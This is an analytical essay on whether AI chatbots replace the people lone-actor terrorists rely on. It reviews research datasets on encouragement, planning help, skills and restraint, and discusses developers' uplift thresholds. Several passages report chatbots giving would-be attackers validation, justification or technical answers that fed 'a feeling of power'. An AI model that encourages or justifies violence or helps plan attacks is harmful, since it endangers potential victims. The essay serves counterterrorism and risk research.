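# Does AI replace the people lone attackers usually rely on?

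## Lone attackers, the people around them and what substitution means

Lone-actor terrorism is political violence by one person who neither belongs to a terrorist group nor takes orders from one. Groups still commit most terrorist violence, but attacks such as that of Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, have drawn the attention of police and researchers to lone attackers. One reason for concern is that a person with no accomplices has nobody to exchange messages with, and the authorities discover some plots through such messages.

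Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*, studied 55 people in Europe and North America whom the literature commonly treats as lone attackers. Most had social ties that strengthened their motivation or ability to attack. A chatbot can now seemingly do some of what those other people did, such as agreeing, explaining and keeping a person company at any hour. Whether it replaces them, and for which purposes, affects who is likely to attempt an attack and how others might notice in time.

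Many threat models for AI assume that someone already wants to attack and mainly lacks the know-how. (A threat model is an explicit account of who might cause a harm, by what steps, how likely each step is and what could stop it.) Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, has a threshold for systems that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's threshold is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, as quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that their systems would meaningfully help novices.

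This view is narrower than it may look, partly on purpose, since Anthropic deals with harms short of catastrophe under other policies. The developers also recognize barriers other than knowledge. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* names physical access to laboratories and materials as a remaining barrier. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the International AI Safety Report likewise finds substantial uncertainty about the real-world risk because of practical barriers. But this view leaves out motive. The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET) makes a similar complaint about counterterrorism, that most analyses treat AI as a tool for someone who already intends harm.

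### Who counts as a lone actor

*Radicalization patterns and modes of attack planning and preparation among lone-actor terrorists* (Lindekilde, O'Connor and Schuurman, 2017) defines a lone actor as someone who carries out an attack alone, has no direct affiliation with a terrorist group, and is not under the direct command or influence of a leader or group. People who radicalised in a group but later attacked alone still qualify.

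Some real cases are hard to classify under these criteria. Mohammed Bouyeri, who murdered the Dutch filmmaker Theo van Gogh in 2004, appears to have planned and acted alone, but he took part in a jihadist circle known as the Hofstadgroup. Counting him as a lone actor requires a rather strict reading of "direct affiliation". Nicky Reilly, who attempted a bombing in Exeter in 2008, is even harder to classify. Lindekilde and colleagues use his case to illustrate attackers whom a movement recruits, grooms and then encourages to act on their own, and they place such people at the margins of the lone-actor category.

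There has long been disagreement about who counts as a lone attacker. *Lone-Actor Terrorism* (Bakker and de Roy van Zuijdewijn, 2015) describes a workshop in The Hague where academics and officials tried to agree on a definition. Some wanted to include only single individuals, because people who radicalise together put pressure on one another. Others would have included cells of two or three, because they cared about whether the plotters communicated with the outside world and so gave the authorities a chance of finding them. Most participants could accept a definition that covers one ideologically motivated perpetrator who acts without direct support or direction. The project used a wider definition for collecting data, which included small cells and some attackers of unclear ideology, to avoid excluding cases too early.

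Participants at that workshop who insisted on a single perpetrator had to ask how far an online community could socialise and mobilise someone as a group does in person. The same question now applies to chatbots, which the definitions don't address. Read literally, the three criteria would still make a person whom a chatbot had encouraged for months a lone actor, because a chatbot is neither a leader nor a group.

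In *End of the Lone Wolf*, Schuurman, Lindekilde and colleagues (2017) reject the term "lone wolf", however it is defined. American right-wing extremists coined the term, and it implies a cunning and lethality that most of these attackers lack. The usual examples, Breivik and Ted Kaczynski (the "Unabomber", who killed three people over seventeen years), were exceptionally isolated and skilled. Being alone is also more the result of a person's dealings with others than a trait. David Copeland, who bombed London in 1999, may have tried to form a neo-Nazi cell first. The researchers therefore prefer a continuum from truly alone to group-based, and suspect that most supposed lone wolves are nearer the group end than the name suggests.

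Lindekilde and colleagues describe some of the positions in between. Some attackers stay on the edge of a radical milieu, the wider set of people, online and offline, who support an extremist cause. They pick up its ideas but never fully join, because they lack the confidence to put themselves forward or because the others find them domineering or erratic. Other attackers were full members who dropped out, or who stayed active while pursuing a private plot. A person whom the milieu doesn't fully accept seems to have more gaps for a chatbot to fill than one with comrades.

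The continuum makes counting awkward because a dataset needs a cut-off. Schuurman and colleagues expected readers of the 2018 study to ask why it included people with extremist ties. They answered that they had started from a dataset of people commonly seen as lone actors and found the ties during their analysis.

Outliers also matter in the argument over AI. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) dispute the importance of tacit knowledge as a barrier to biological weapons. Tacit knowledge is the kind people acquire by practice and find hard to write down. One of the paper's cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist, evidently Breivik, who managed difficult technical work. He is not typical of lone attackers, but the rare capable individual may be the right one to study when assessing the risk of catastrophe. Schuurman and colleagues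 themselves warn that the few who keep their plans secret are among the most dangerous.

### Motivation and perceived capability

The 2018 study describes two processes behind an attack, motivation and capability. In the study, motivation is a person's attention to the goal of planning, preparing and committing an attack. It arises from friction between the person and their surroundings, and it can fade. Capability is the person's own sense of being able to carry out the attack. If either fails, the attack does not happen. A threat alone is therefore weak evidence of danger, because many people make threats but far fewer acquire even rudimentary means to carry them out.

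Intention and capability sustain each other. Someone who wants to attack looks for the means, and someone who comes to believe that an attack is feasible finds it easier to go on wanting it. The researchers write that without "some sense that something is doable", most people cannot keep up the drive. They also wonder whether they gave capability too little weight. Many of the attackers seem to have begun gathering means before they thought much about what exactly they would do, so intention may sometimes follow capability.

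Capability in this sense includes equipment, basic competence and the ability to overcome the ordinary moral barrier to killing. Earlier research suggests that overcoming this barrier is harder for a person alone than for a member of a group. Lone actors often look for someone with authority to tell them that violence is legitimate, and some ask for practical help from people who may give it without knowing its purpose.

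The researchers assumed all this from the start. They took the framework from criminology and tied each of their 198 variables to one process or the other, so the data could hardly have contradicted it. One person did the coding, mostly from public sources, and no second coder formally checked it. CREST's *Analysing lone actor terrorism* treats motivation and capability in much the same way, as temporary states that circumstances can generate or suppress, but it comes out of the same line of research, so it is not independent support. The framework is mainly useful for sorting what other people contribute.

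A technical answer may also strengthen an attacker's motive, an effect that a knowledge-first threat model would miss. An unnamed threat assessment specialist told Mother Jones (2026) about roughly half a dozen recent cases in which technical information from a chatbot gave insecure people "a feeling of power". This is one person's reading of a handful of cases, but it is consistent with the framework. Since believing in their own power is what keeps such people going, a wrong answer might work as well as a right one for as long as they trust it.

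### Six functions, one of which works against the attacker

*How “Alone” are Lone-Actors?* (2018) divides the people around an attacker into ideological, signalling and support networks. Dividing them more finely, by function, is more useful for judging whether AI replaces them, because a chatbot could perform one function well and be useless for another.

- Encouragement and justification. Someone says that violence is right, or urges it. Martin Couture-Rouleau attacked a Canadian soldier in October 2014, shortly after a spokesman for Islamic State had publicly called for attacks on Canadians, as Lindekilde and colleagues recount.
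- Belonging and status. The attacker has a place among people who share the cause, and some standing in their eyes. Bouyeri was a central figure in the Hofstadgroup.
- Planning help. An acquaintance helps to choose a target, for instance.
- Skills. An instructor teaches someone to handle a weapon, quite possibly with no idea why the pupil wants to learn.
- Material help. This means goods, money, transport or space. Terry Nichols helped Timothy McVeigh, the Oklahoma City bomber of 1995, to rent storage space, one of several examples that Schuurman and colleagues give.
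- Restraint. A friend argues back, a relative steps in or a workmate goes to the police. Some attackers in the same research had shown colleagues execution videos, and each of those colleagues had an opening to object or report.

Restraint differs from the other things people provide because it works against the attacker. It often comes from the same people who provide the rest. A brother, for example, may share the grievance and still be appalled by the plan. When a person loses touch with others, the loss of help makes an attack less likely, but the loss of opposition makes it more likely.

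Lindekilde and colleagues call the second effect "unfreezing". Bereavement, divorce or a prison term cuts a person off from everyday routines and relationships, and leaves them with less to lose. Omar el-Hussein left prison with few social relations and asked the Danish social services for help finding a job. He got none, and soon afterwards he shot two people dead in Copenhagen. The researchers think the refusal may have set off the attack, though he also had a recent attack in Paris as an example to follow.

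Which effect is stronger presumably varies from person to person. A chatbot might supply some of the help without the opposition that used to come with it. But it could also have the opposite effect, because its replies can contradict the user and its provider can make a referral, a report to the police about someone who may be dangerous.

### The kinds of AI system

General chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions on almost any subject, but their developers train them to refuse some requests. Companion chatbots offer an ongoing emotional relationship. The Defence Horizon Journal's *Lone-Actor Terrorism In The Age Of Relational Machines* reports that people had downloaded companion apps more than 220 million times by mid-2025, and argues that the typical user resembles the lone attacker in isolation and grievance. That comparison is weak, because nearly all of those users will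 never hurt anyone and the research on lone attackers found most of them to be less isolated than their reputation suggests.

Agents answer questions and also take actions, such as browsing, messaging or buying. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. Users can run it on their own machines, where the developer does not see the conversations and so cannot report them.

### When AI replaces a person

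Substitution means that AI supplies a function the attacker would otherwise have got, or needed to get, from a person. According to CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, lone actors "can potentially create their own radicalizers" with chatbots. Substitution is easy to assert, but showing that it happened in a given case requires evidence that the function mattered to the outcome, that the model could supply it to this person, and that the person would otherwise have lacked it or got it from someone else.

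A claim can fail on any of these conditions. Help with planning makes no difference to an attack that needed hardly any planning. A model that flatters one user may refuse another. Some people will not care what a machine thinks of them, whereas a preacher's approval counts because of who the preacher is. The last condition is the hardest to establish, because nobody can observe what the attacker would have done without the chatbot. *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* reports that an expert told the UK parliament that court filings increasingly document suspects asking language models for ideological validation or justification as well as for instructions. Such a request shows what the suspect wanted from the model, but not that the answer made a difference or that nobody else was offering the same.

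If someone spends every evening in a forum whose members cheer on talk of violence, and then hears similar things from a chatbot, the AI is adding to encouragement that people already supply. This addition may still be dangerous if the extra encouragement leads the person to attack, but the person has not lost or replaced anybody. If the forum had thrown the person out and they had nowhere else to turn, the same conversation could be substitution.

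According to Small Wars Journal (2025), plotters have long relied on forums, social media and messaging apps for guidance and are now turning to AI products. A chatbot used in place of a search engine or a manual is a convenience and doesn't replace a human helper. The plotter may only have saved some time. OpenAI's threshold guards against mistaking this for real help, because it compares the model with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. However, it doesn't compare the model with the help a knowledgeable friend would have given.

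An AI system can substitute for a person without providing uplift, which is the increase in someone's ability to cause harm compared with what they could do without the system. If a chatbot explains something that a friend would have explained just as well, there is no uplift, but the friend never hears the question. Forums are harder to classify because they offer both technical information and contact with other people. Someone who takes technical questions to a chatbot instead of a forum may gain only speed, but still lose contact with members who would have encouraged, mocked or reported them.

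## What the lone-actor datasets show that other people supply

Several research teams have studied lone attackers case by case and recorded who was around them and what those people did. These records can be used to estimate how often attackers got each kind of help before chatbots existed. However, the datasets were built for other purposes, and their variables only roughly match the six functions. To estimate the rate for a function, one has to find the closest variable, check what the coders (the people who turn the sources into data) accepted as a "yes", and count the cases they couldn't code either way.

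### Fifty-five well-documented attackers

The 2018 study by Schuurman and colleagues is the easiest to use because it separates help with planning from help with preparation and reports the share of unknown cases for most variables. It covers 55 people, with cases from 1978 to 2015, although the paper elsewhere gives 1986 as the first year. Of the 55, 38% were Islamists, 29% right-wing extremists and 15% opponents of abortion. About three quarters carried out an attack, and the authorities arrested the others when their preparations were well advanced.

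Most of the 55 lone actors knew people who shared their cause. 62% had contact with people who were clearly radical, extremist or terrorist, and 33% mixed with leaders or authority figures from such circles. Fewer (31%) had ever belonged to a radical group or taken part in one, often on its fringes, according to their peers.

Practical help was rarer. In this study, 16% had help with planning, which means choosing a target and working out how to attack it, and 29% had help with preparation, such as getting weapons, money or skills. Help included advice on targets, guidance on weapons and a place to hide afterwards. Someone outside pressed the attacker to act, or guided them towards it, in only two cases.

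According to the study, 78% of the attackers had outside sources of encouragement or justification for violence. This figure is the highest and the easiest to misread, because the sources include ideological writings and recordings, as well as "role models" such as leading jihadists or the murderers of abortion providers, whom the attackers came across through the same media. A man who reads a pamphlet alone is counted in the same way as a man whose friend tells him that killing is right.

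The paper doesn't separate encouragement from people and encouragement from material in the 78%. That percentage corresponds to 43 of the 55 attackers, but only 34 of the 55 had contact with radicals, so at least nine found encouragement without any such contact on record. The true number may be much higher, because the radicals an attacker knew may not have approved of violence or even discussed it with the attacker.

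A chatbot that takes over from a book doesn't replace a person, so the 78% is useful here mainly as an upper limit on how often people did this job in conversation, leaving aside the cases with missing information.

### What the unknown cases could change

For 7% of the sample, the coder could not establish whether anyone had helped with preparation. The true share of attackers in the sample who had help therefore lies between 29%, if none of those cases involved help, and 36%, if all of them did.

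Of the 55 attackers, 16 had help with preparation, and it is unknown whether four others did, so the total is between 16 and 20. Excluding the four unknown cases gives 16 of 51, or 31%, but this assumes that the undocumented attackers resemble the documented ones, and there is no particular reason to think so.

The same calculation gives 16–27% for planning help and 78–87% for encouragement. For some variables the range is so wide that the headline figure is nearly useless. Contact with leaders or authority figures could be anywhere from 33% to 49%. Formal firearms training, which usually involves an instructor, could be from 35% to 64%, because data were missing for almost a third of the sample.

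The paper doesn't give a combined figure for attackers who had practical help with planning or preparation, but the total must be between 16 and 25. Nine people had planning help and 16 had preparation help, so the total is 16 if all nine also had preparation help and 25 if none of them did. That is between 29% and 45% of the sample, so the coder recorded no practical help for most of the attackers.

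These ranges allow only for gaps that the coder noticed. They don't allow for a "no" that should have been a "yes", for instance because a friend who lent money never told anyone, or for chance in a sample this small. If the 55 were a random draw from all lone attackers, sampling error alone would give a 95% interval of about 19% to 42% for the rate of preparation help. They were far from a random draw, so the real uncertainty is greater than that interval shows.

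### Other datasets on lone attackers

In *Bombing Alone*, Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014) analysed 119 lone-actor terrorists and concluded that many of them, but not all, were socially isolated. They also found that lone actors regularly engaged in observable activities with a wider movement, pressure group or terrorist organisation. These findings agree with the 2018 results but only weakly confirm them, because 43 of the 55 people in the 2018 study were also among the 119.

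Gill (2020), in *The Data Collection Challenge*, candidly explains how the team assembled the larger set. The US Department of Homeland Security had given them a year to build it from scratch, and they had promised statistics that needed a large sample. They therefore stretched the definition of a lone actor to include pairs who plotted together without a wider network, and "solo terrorists" whom a group had trained and equipped but who attacked alone. They also kept to cases after 1990, because the news archive they relied on had little about earlier ones. Because they recorded which cases met which criterion, they could later drop the doubtful categories and see whether the results changed.

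British police files provide a check on the studies based on newspapers and court records. *What do closed source data tell us about lone-actor terrorist behaviour?*, by Gill, Corner and colleagues, uses material that police analysts drew from case files, intelligence reports and interviews with officers. It covers 49 people who carried out or planned attacks in the UK between 1995 and 2015. Of these, 51% met members of a wider network face to face, 59% dealt with them online, and 88% had read or watched a movement's propaganda. The sample includes pairs and individuals with links to a group's command, so it probably shows more human support than a sample of strictly defined lone actors would.

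The Countering Lone-Actor Terrorism project, led by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, errs in the other direction. Bakker and de Roy van Zuijdewijn described how it arrived at its working definition, which excluded anyone who had direct support in planning, preparing or carrying out the attack. The rate of practical help in its dataset is therefore zero by design, and it would be a mistake to cite that as a finding. By 2016 the project had data on 120 people behind 98 plots in thirty European countries. Of these people, 67% had never been active in an extremist group, and only 15% had a link to a violent one at the time of the attack.

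A 2019 FBI study examined 52 American attackers, with cases from 1972 to 2015. It included only people who were both the main architect of their attack and the main actor in it, so some could have had minor helpers. According to the security news site HSToday, half of the attackers had a relative or associate who sympathised with an extremist ideology, though sympathising is not the same as helping with an attack. Good Morning America's *FBI stresses prevention, says offenders are 'rarely completely isolated'* describes the ideology as "anti-government", but the broader "extremist" seems likelier to be right, because only a quarter of the attackers were themselves anti-government extremists.

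The table gives the nearest available figure for each function. The ranges in the first column of figures allow for unknown cases. The other columns give single values because their sources do not report unknown cases for these variables.

| Function | Schuurman and colleagues (55 people) | Gill and colleagues, UK police files (49) | RUSI-led project (120) | FBI study, as told by HSToday (52) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
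| Encouragement and justification | 78–87%, including material | 88% used a movement's propaganda | – | – |
| Belonging and status | 31–35% were in a radical group at some time; 62–71% had contact with radicals | 51% met members of a wider network; 59% dealt with them online | 33% at most were ever active in an extremist group | Half had a sympathetic relative or associate |
| Planning help | 16–27% | – | Excluded by definition | – |
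| Skills | 35–64% took firearms training | 16% had hands-on training | Direct help excluded by definition | – |
| Material help | 29–36% had help with preparation, which can also mean skills | – | Excluded by definition | – |
| Restraint | – | 63% had a bystander who saw worrying behaviour | – | A quarter had someone who knew of the planning or preparation |

Figures in the same row are not always comparable. The two for encouragement look alike, but one counts exposure to anything that encouraged or justified violence, and the other counts the use of a movement's literature, which may not have called for violence. For belonging, the sources count different relationships, from membership to having a like-minded cousin. None of the sources measures status.

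The figures for skills differ because the coders recorded different things. A firearms course at a commercial range is training even if the pupil takes it for sport, but the British researchers recorded training for an attack. In their sample, 16% had hands-on training and 82% learned from online sources, though the two groups can overlap. By 2015, then, most British lone attackers were already learning without a human teacher. Similarly, Binder and Kenyon (2022) report in *Terrorism and the internet* that, among 223 terrorists in the UK, lone actors were 2.64 times as likely as group-based ones to learn online. For such a person, a chatbot that explains things is mostly an alternative to web pages and videos.

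Of these functions, restraint is the one the datasets cover worst. The bottom row counts people who were in a position to object or report because they saw worrying behaviour or knew of the preparations, but it doesn't show how many of them did anything. The datasets also can't include cases in which restraint worked early. If a man's sister talked him out of an attack at the outset, for example, there was no case to record.

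### Newer datasets

Work since 2023 has added many cases but is less useful for estimating rates for each function. McBride, Strayer and colleagues (2025), in *Domestic Terrorism Offender-Level Database (DTOLD)*, assembled 217 variables on 319 people who carried out attacks in the United States between 2001 and 2020. They excluded 53 attackers with Islamist motives, reasoning that Islamist extremism does not derive from domestic influences. Two coders worked on every case, which is better practice than using one, as the 2018 study did.

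The database places people who attacked alone or in groups on one scale of affiliation. The researchers scored each person's ties using 20 variables, giving, for example, three points for training or resources from an extremist group and two for a radicalised friend or relative. Most people scored in the middle and hardly anyone scored zero, whereas scores should cluster at both ends if lone and group attackers were distinct types. This supports the idea of a continuum, and it comes from a different team and largely different cases.

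A person can score low without being socially isolated. The man who shot at Republican politicians during baseball practice in 2017 scored four. He was married and had run a successful business for a time, but he lacked ties to extremists.

A single score is poorly suited to the question of substitution because it adds together different kinds of connection. Someone whom a group trained (three points) and who took inspiration from an earlier attack (one point) scores four. So does someone with a radicalised brother (two) who once had direct contact with a member of a violent group (two), though this second person may have had only company and no training. The data file is public, so anyone could count the separate variables instead.

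McBride and colleagues handled missing information differently. Where a value was missing from the affiliation score, they filled in the most common answer, separately for attackers who killed or injured people and for those who did not. They reasoned that treating every gap as a "no" would make poorly documented people look more isolated than they were. This method is sensible enough for comparing scores, but if it were used to estimate the rate of a function that most attackers lacked, it would turn every unknown into a "no" and return the lower bound.

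Craciunas and Muro (2025) collected data on 56 attacks and plots by 46 lone actors in Europe to chart how the number of incidents changed over time. They included a case only if nothing indicated that a terrorist organisation had helped. The RUSI-led researchers had required positive evidence that a case met each criterion. An attacker they would have excluded for lack of documentation therefore counts as unaided under Craciunas and Muro's rule.

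### How the choice of cases affects the rates

To get their 55 cases, Schuurman and colleagues ranked the 119 people in the older dataset by how much material existed on their planning and preparation, and took those with the most. They then added twelve cases that looked equally well documented. They seem to have had little alternative, given what they wanted to study. But people with friends leave more witnesses, and a trial in which an accomplice testifies produces more records, so the selection has probably pushed up the rates of contact and help, though nobody can calculate by how much.

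Other gaps in the data may have the same effect. McBride and colleagues found no identified perpetrator for 237 of the 599 attacks in the period they studied, or about 40%. Unidentified attackers plausibly confided in few people and needed little from them. The researchers also found less information on minor attacks than on notorious ones. But reporters and courts surely miss many small favours, such as a lift, a loan or a borrowed garage, which would make the recorded rates of material help too low. It isn't obvious which error is larger.

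Definitions matter at least as much. A rule like the RUSI-led project's would exclude Timothy McVeigh because Terry Nichols helped him prepare. Most definitions also exclude people who acted on a group's orders, so the two cases of outside pressure among the 55 are weak evidence of how common such pressure is among attackers generally.

Nearly all the cases predate ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so the rates are a useful baseline for what attackers got from people when a chatbot wasn't an option. But they also reflect an older internet. Most of the 55 cases date from before 2011, and the balance between meeting people and reading things online has presumably shifted since then. Even the British files, which run to 2015, show more online than face-to-face contact.

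Most of these samples contain only attackers, and when researchers do include a comparison group, it often consists of violent people too. *Disaggregating Lone-actor Grievance-fuelled Violence* (Clemmow, Gill and colleagues, 2020), for instance, compares lone-actor terrorists with mass murderers. This can show how the two groups differ, but not whether knowing an extremist or reading propaganda is unusual among people in general.

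### What ordinary people report

To find out, researchers have to ask people who haven't attacked anyone. *The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) turned the items of a lone-actor codebook into a survey of 2,108 adults in the UK, the United States and western Europe. It used the survey to estimate base rates, meaning how common each item is in the general population, and compared the answers with data on 125 lone-actor terrorists.

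People may not admit to looking at extremist propaganda, so the researchers also tried an indirect method. They showed respondents a list of statements and asked only how many were true of them. One group saw a list of harmless statements, and another saw the same list with a sensitive one added. The difference between the two groups' averages should equal the share of people to whom the sensitive statement applies. But the method failed, giving an impossible estimate that minus 40% of the public had dealt with extremists online, so the researchers instead used the answers of the 706 people they had asked directly.

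About 20% of those people had engaged with an extremist group's propaganda, 11% had interacted with extremists online and 7% had done so face to face. Only 0.1% had joined an extremist group. In the full sample, 23% knew of someone else who held an extremist ideology.

Attackers were more likely than the public to show most of these kinds of exposure. The exceptions involved material by or about other lone attackers, where there was no reliable difference. A news archive about earlier killers on a suspect's computer is therefore a doubtful warning sign, since 19 percent of the people in the survey had looked at such material too.

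Perhaps surprisingly, members of the public reported more recent stressors and similar situational factors, such as money problems or trouble in relationships, than were on record for the attackers (an average of 5.3 against 3.2). A researcher who looked only at attackers might have found that many had money problems and concluded that money problems lead to terrorism.

Part of that contrast comes from the method. Survey respondents described their own lives, while the facts about the attackers came from court papers and the press. Respondents could report minor events, such as a broken promise, that a newspaper is unlikely to mention in its coverage of a terrorist. The samples also differ in sex and age, since 55% of the respondents were women and none was older than 50, while 98% of the attackers were men. A survey of men with the attackers' ages and backgrounds might well find more contact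 with extremism than 7% or 11%.

As a rough comparison, 88% of the British attackers had used a movement's propaganda, against 20% of the public, which makes it about four and a half times as common among the attackers. Face-to-face contact was about seven times as common. If, for illustration, one adult in a million will attempt an attack, the chance for someone who has used propaganda is still only roughly one in 220,000, so even this strong association is almost useless for picking out an individual.

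The same caution will apply to chatbots. If many people start discussing their grievances with AI systems, many attackers will have done so too, and that alone won't show that the systems contributed anything.

The survey also touched on restraint. Of the respondents, 89% said their family disapproved of violence, and 85% said their community did. The researchers had no matching data for the attackers, so they could not test whether lone attackers had fewer people around them who disapproved of violence.

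### From frequency to importance

Encouragement and justification were most common in the 2018 study, at 78–87%, followed by contact with other radicals at 62–71%. These ranges do not overlap, so the unknown cases could not reverse that order. Group membership (31–35%) and help with preparation (29–36%) are too close to rank. Help with planning was least common, at 16–27%, but its upper limit is only one person below the lower limit for preparation help, so a few coding errors could make their order uncertain. Skills and material help cannot be ranked separately because the study counts both under preparation, and restraint is not ranked.

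How common each function was doesn't show how much attackers needed it. Even for encouragement, the most common function, the coder looked and found none in seven of the 55 cases, not counting the unknowns. Much of what the other attackers used was sold openly or easy to find online. If one source had disappeared, most of them could have turned to another, so although help was common, no particular supplier of it was important.

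A rare kind of help can matter more than a common one, and the percentage of lone actors who received it doesn't show how much it mattered. Nine people had assistance with planning, which may have made no difference or may have decided whether there was an attack at all.

The datasets also include only people who attacked or came close to it. They leave out anyone who wanted to attack, looked for a person to teach him, found nobody and gave up. If there are many such people, then the scarcity of skilled help was preventing attacks, yet the recorded rate of such help would still be low, because people who went without it rarely got far enough to be counted. A capable chatbot would also make the most difference to these people.

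## How much help from other people changes an attack

One way to estimate how much help changes an attack is to compare attackers who had little help with those who had more. But whatever left a person without help, such as an erratic temper, may also make that person a worse planner.

### Six ways of ending up alone

Lindekilde and colleagues build on earlier work with Stefan Malthaner, in which they reconstructed the histories of 25 lone attackers. They worked backwards from each attack to see how the person had gained and lost contact with other radicals. They call attackers who stayed on the edge of a radical milieu "peripheral" and those who had been full members "embedded", and divide each type into three variants.

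| Pathway | Tie to the radical milieu | Why the person attacked alone | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peripheral: withdrawn | Spends time around radicals without joining | Lacks the confidence to volunteer | The young man who shot American soldiers in Germany in 2011 |
| Peripheral: antisocial | Tries repeatedly to take part | Others find the person narcissistic or domineering | Breivik |
| Peripheral: volatile | Comes and goes | Others think the person unreliable, with good reason | El-Hussein |
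| Embedded: formerly | Used to be a full member | Has left a group abroad, or comrades keep away for fear of the police | The former al-Shabaab fighter who attacked the cartoonist Kurt Westergaard in 2010 |
| Embedded: autonomous | Is still active | Expects to do better alone, or feels a personal duty | Bouyeri |
| Embedded: supported | Has recruiters who offer some guidance | The movement wants a lone attack | Reilly |

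Antisocial and volatile attackers lacked help because other people rejected them. Some formerly embedded attackers lost help because their comrades suspected that the police knew about them and cut them off. These people have the most to gain from a substitute, since a chatbot will keep answering a user whom militants would reject. Withdrawn attackers, whom nobody had turned away, might also benefit because typing a question takes less courage than approaching a militant. Autonomous attackers already had comrades they could have asked for help.

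The rejected types would probably not benefit equally from a substitute. Volatile attackers are impulsive and spend little time studying their cause, so patient advice on planning might not help many of them. They are often popular outside the radical milieu, so they may not need the company either. Someone like Breivik, who kept trying to join the radical milieu, seems more able to use an adviser.

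### Volatile and autonomous attackers compared

The most common types among the 55 attackers in the 2018 dataset were the autonomous (23 people) and the volatile (10). Lindekilde and colleagues compared how these two groups planned and prepared.

| | Volatile (10) | Autonomous (23) |
|---|---|---|
| Had contact with radical leaders | 1 | 14 |
| Had help with planning | 0 | 6 |
| Had help with preparation | 2 | 8 |
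| Kept to the planned target | 4 | 17 |
| Began planning, on average | 4 months before | 10 months before |
| Began preparing, on average | 4 months before | 48 months before |
| Carried out an attack, including failed ones | 7 | 18 |
| Average deaths | 2 | 10.3 |

The volatile attackers had less help, prepared for a much shorter time and often changed targets. But they were not clearly less likely to attack. Seven of the ten did, compared with 18 of the other 23, which is a small difference in samples of this size. Even the difference in planning help could be due to chance. None of the six people known to have had such help was volatile, but that would happen about one time in eleven if six of the 33 were picked at random. It is also unknown whether two of the volatile attackers had help.

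The large difference in deaths comes from one man, McVeigh, whom the researchers class as autonomous and who killed 168 people. If the average covers the 18 autonomous attackers whose attacks went ahead, as it seems to, they killed about 185 people. The other 17 therefore killed about 17 people, an average of one each, which is lower than the average for volatile attackers. The researchers acknowledge McVeigh's influence on the average, and they think it matters that the deadliest attackers were autonomous. They may be right about rare catastrophes, but one case is weak evidence for that conclusion.

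The paper is also inconsistent about what prompted the attacks. According to its text, volatile attackers were more likely to start planning after a trigger event, by 57% to 40%, but the 57% represents 13 people and there were only ten volatile attackers. The paper's table, which has the percentages the other way round, must therefore be correct. So people with weak ties to a milieu don't seem to have depended more on a public event to start planning.

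Ideology and geography could also explain the differences. Nine of the ten volatile attackers were Islamists, whereas 18 of the 23 autonomous ones were right-wing extremists or opponents of abortion, many of them in the United States, where guns are easier to get. The researchers think ties to a milieu explain the differences better, but they call their findings tentative and ran no significance tests.

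### Lone attackers, pairs and groups

In *Who Commits Terrorism Alone?*, Schuurman and Carthy (2023) compared 45 lone attackers with 58 who belonged to groups, all of them right-wing extremists or jihadists from Western countries. The lone attackers were more isolated, seemed to have weaker social skills, had less experience of nonviolent activism, had spent less time in settings where people join terrorist groups, and radicalised later in life. The researchers suggest that isolation and poor social skills may keep such people out of groups. If so, many lone attackers did not choose to act alone and would have welcomed a substitute for a group.

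However, the evidence on 38 of the 45 lone attackers comes only from secondary sources, such as press reports and court verdicts. Neighbours and journalists who describe a man after he has attacked alone may well remember him as more awkward than he was.

In one study, lone attackers carried out their plans less often than people who worked in pairs or groups. *An analysis of terrorist attack perpetrators in England and Wales* (Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall, 2024) used specialist risk assessments of 143 people sentenced between 1983 and 2021. According to the press release, *Study analyzes differences among lone, pair and group terror attackers* (2024), 30% of the 44 lone attackers carried out their plan, compared with 40% of the 20 people in pairs and 41% of the 79 in groups. The police and security services thwarted most plots of all three kinds.

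The 11-point gap between lone attackers and groups could be due to chance. If everyone's outcome were independent, the 95% interval would run from a 6-point advantage for lone attackers to a 28-point advantage for groups. Members of one group share an outcome, so the actual interval is wider. The sample also leaves out attackers who died before they could be tried, many of whom had presumably carried out their plans.

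Lone attackers may also differ from the others in ways unrelated to help. On a broad definition, 57% of them had a mental illness, a personality disorder or a neurodivergent condition, compared with 10% of the people in groups. If some of these conditions made planning harder, their completion rate would have been lower even with plenty of help.

The evidence on deaths is less consistent. An older estimate by the sociologist Ramón Spaaij is 0.62 deaths per lone-actor incident, against about 1.6 for other terrorism. But according to the literature review by Schuurman and Carthy, lone attackers in the United States have caused more deaths and injuries than groups, while groups remain deadlier elsewhere. An article published by the London School of Economics also finds lone attackers deadlier, though mostly by a small margin. In one comparison, people acting with others caused about 0.6 deaths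 for each death caused by a lone attacker, and only a little over 0.2 casualties for each casualty caused by a lone attacker.

Easy access to guns may explain part of the American pattern, because a lone person there can do great harm without a supplier or instructor. If so, how much help matters depends on how hard the means of attack are to get, and a figure from one country shouldn't be applied to another.

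### Why the comparison is hard to read

Groups keep out people who seem unreliable, as the volatile attackers found, so their members are more capable than the people left to act alone. This makes help look more valuable than it is. But groups also attract surveillance and informants, and any member can reveal the plot, which makes help look less valuable. Groups may also attempt harder attacks, which fail more often.

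In *The Mobilization Puzzle*, Jensen, Doody and colleagues (2023) used a regression to try to separate some of these effects in US extremist plots from 1990 to 2021. A regression estimates how each factor relates to success when the others stay the same. Each additional connection in a plotter's social network was associated with 26% higher odds of success. About 30% of the plots succeeded, and for a plot with that chance of success, one more connection would correspond to a chance of about 35%.

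Other people could also ruin a plot. The odds of success were 93% lower when there was an informant, 92% lower when a bystander tipped off the police, and 82% lower when plotters tried to recruit others. More connections seem to help a plot, but recruiting new people endangers it, and getting advice from an AI would not require recruiting anyone.

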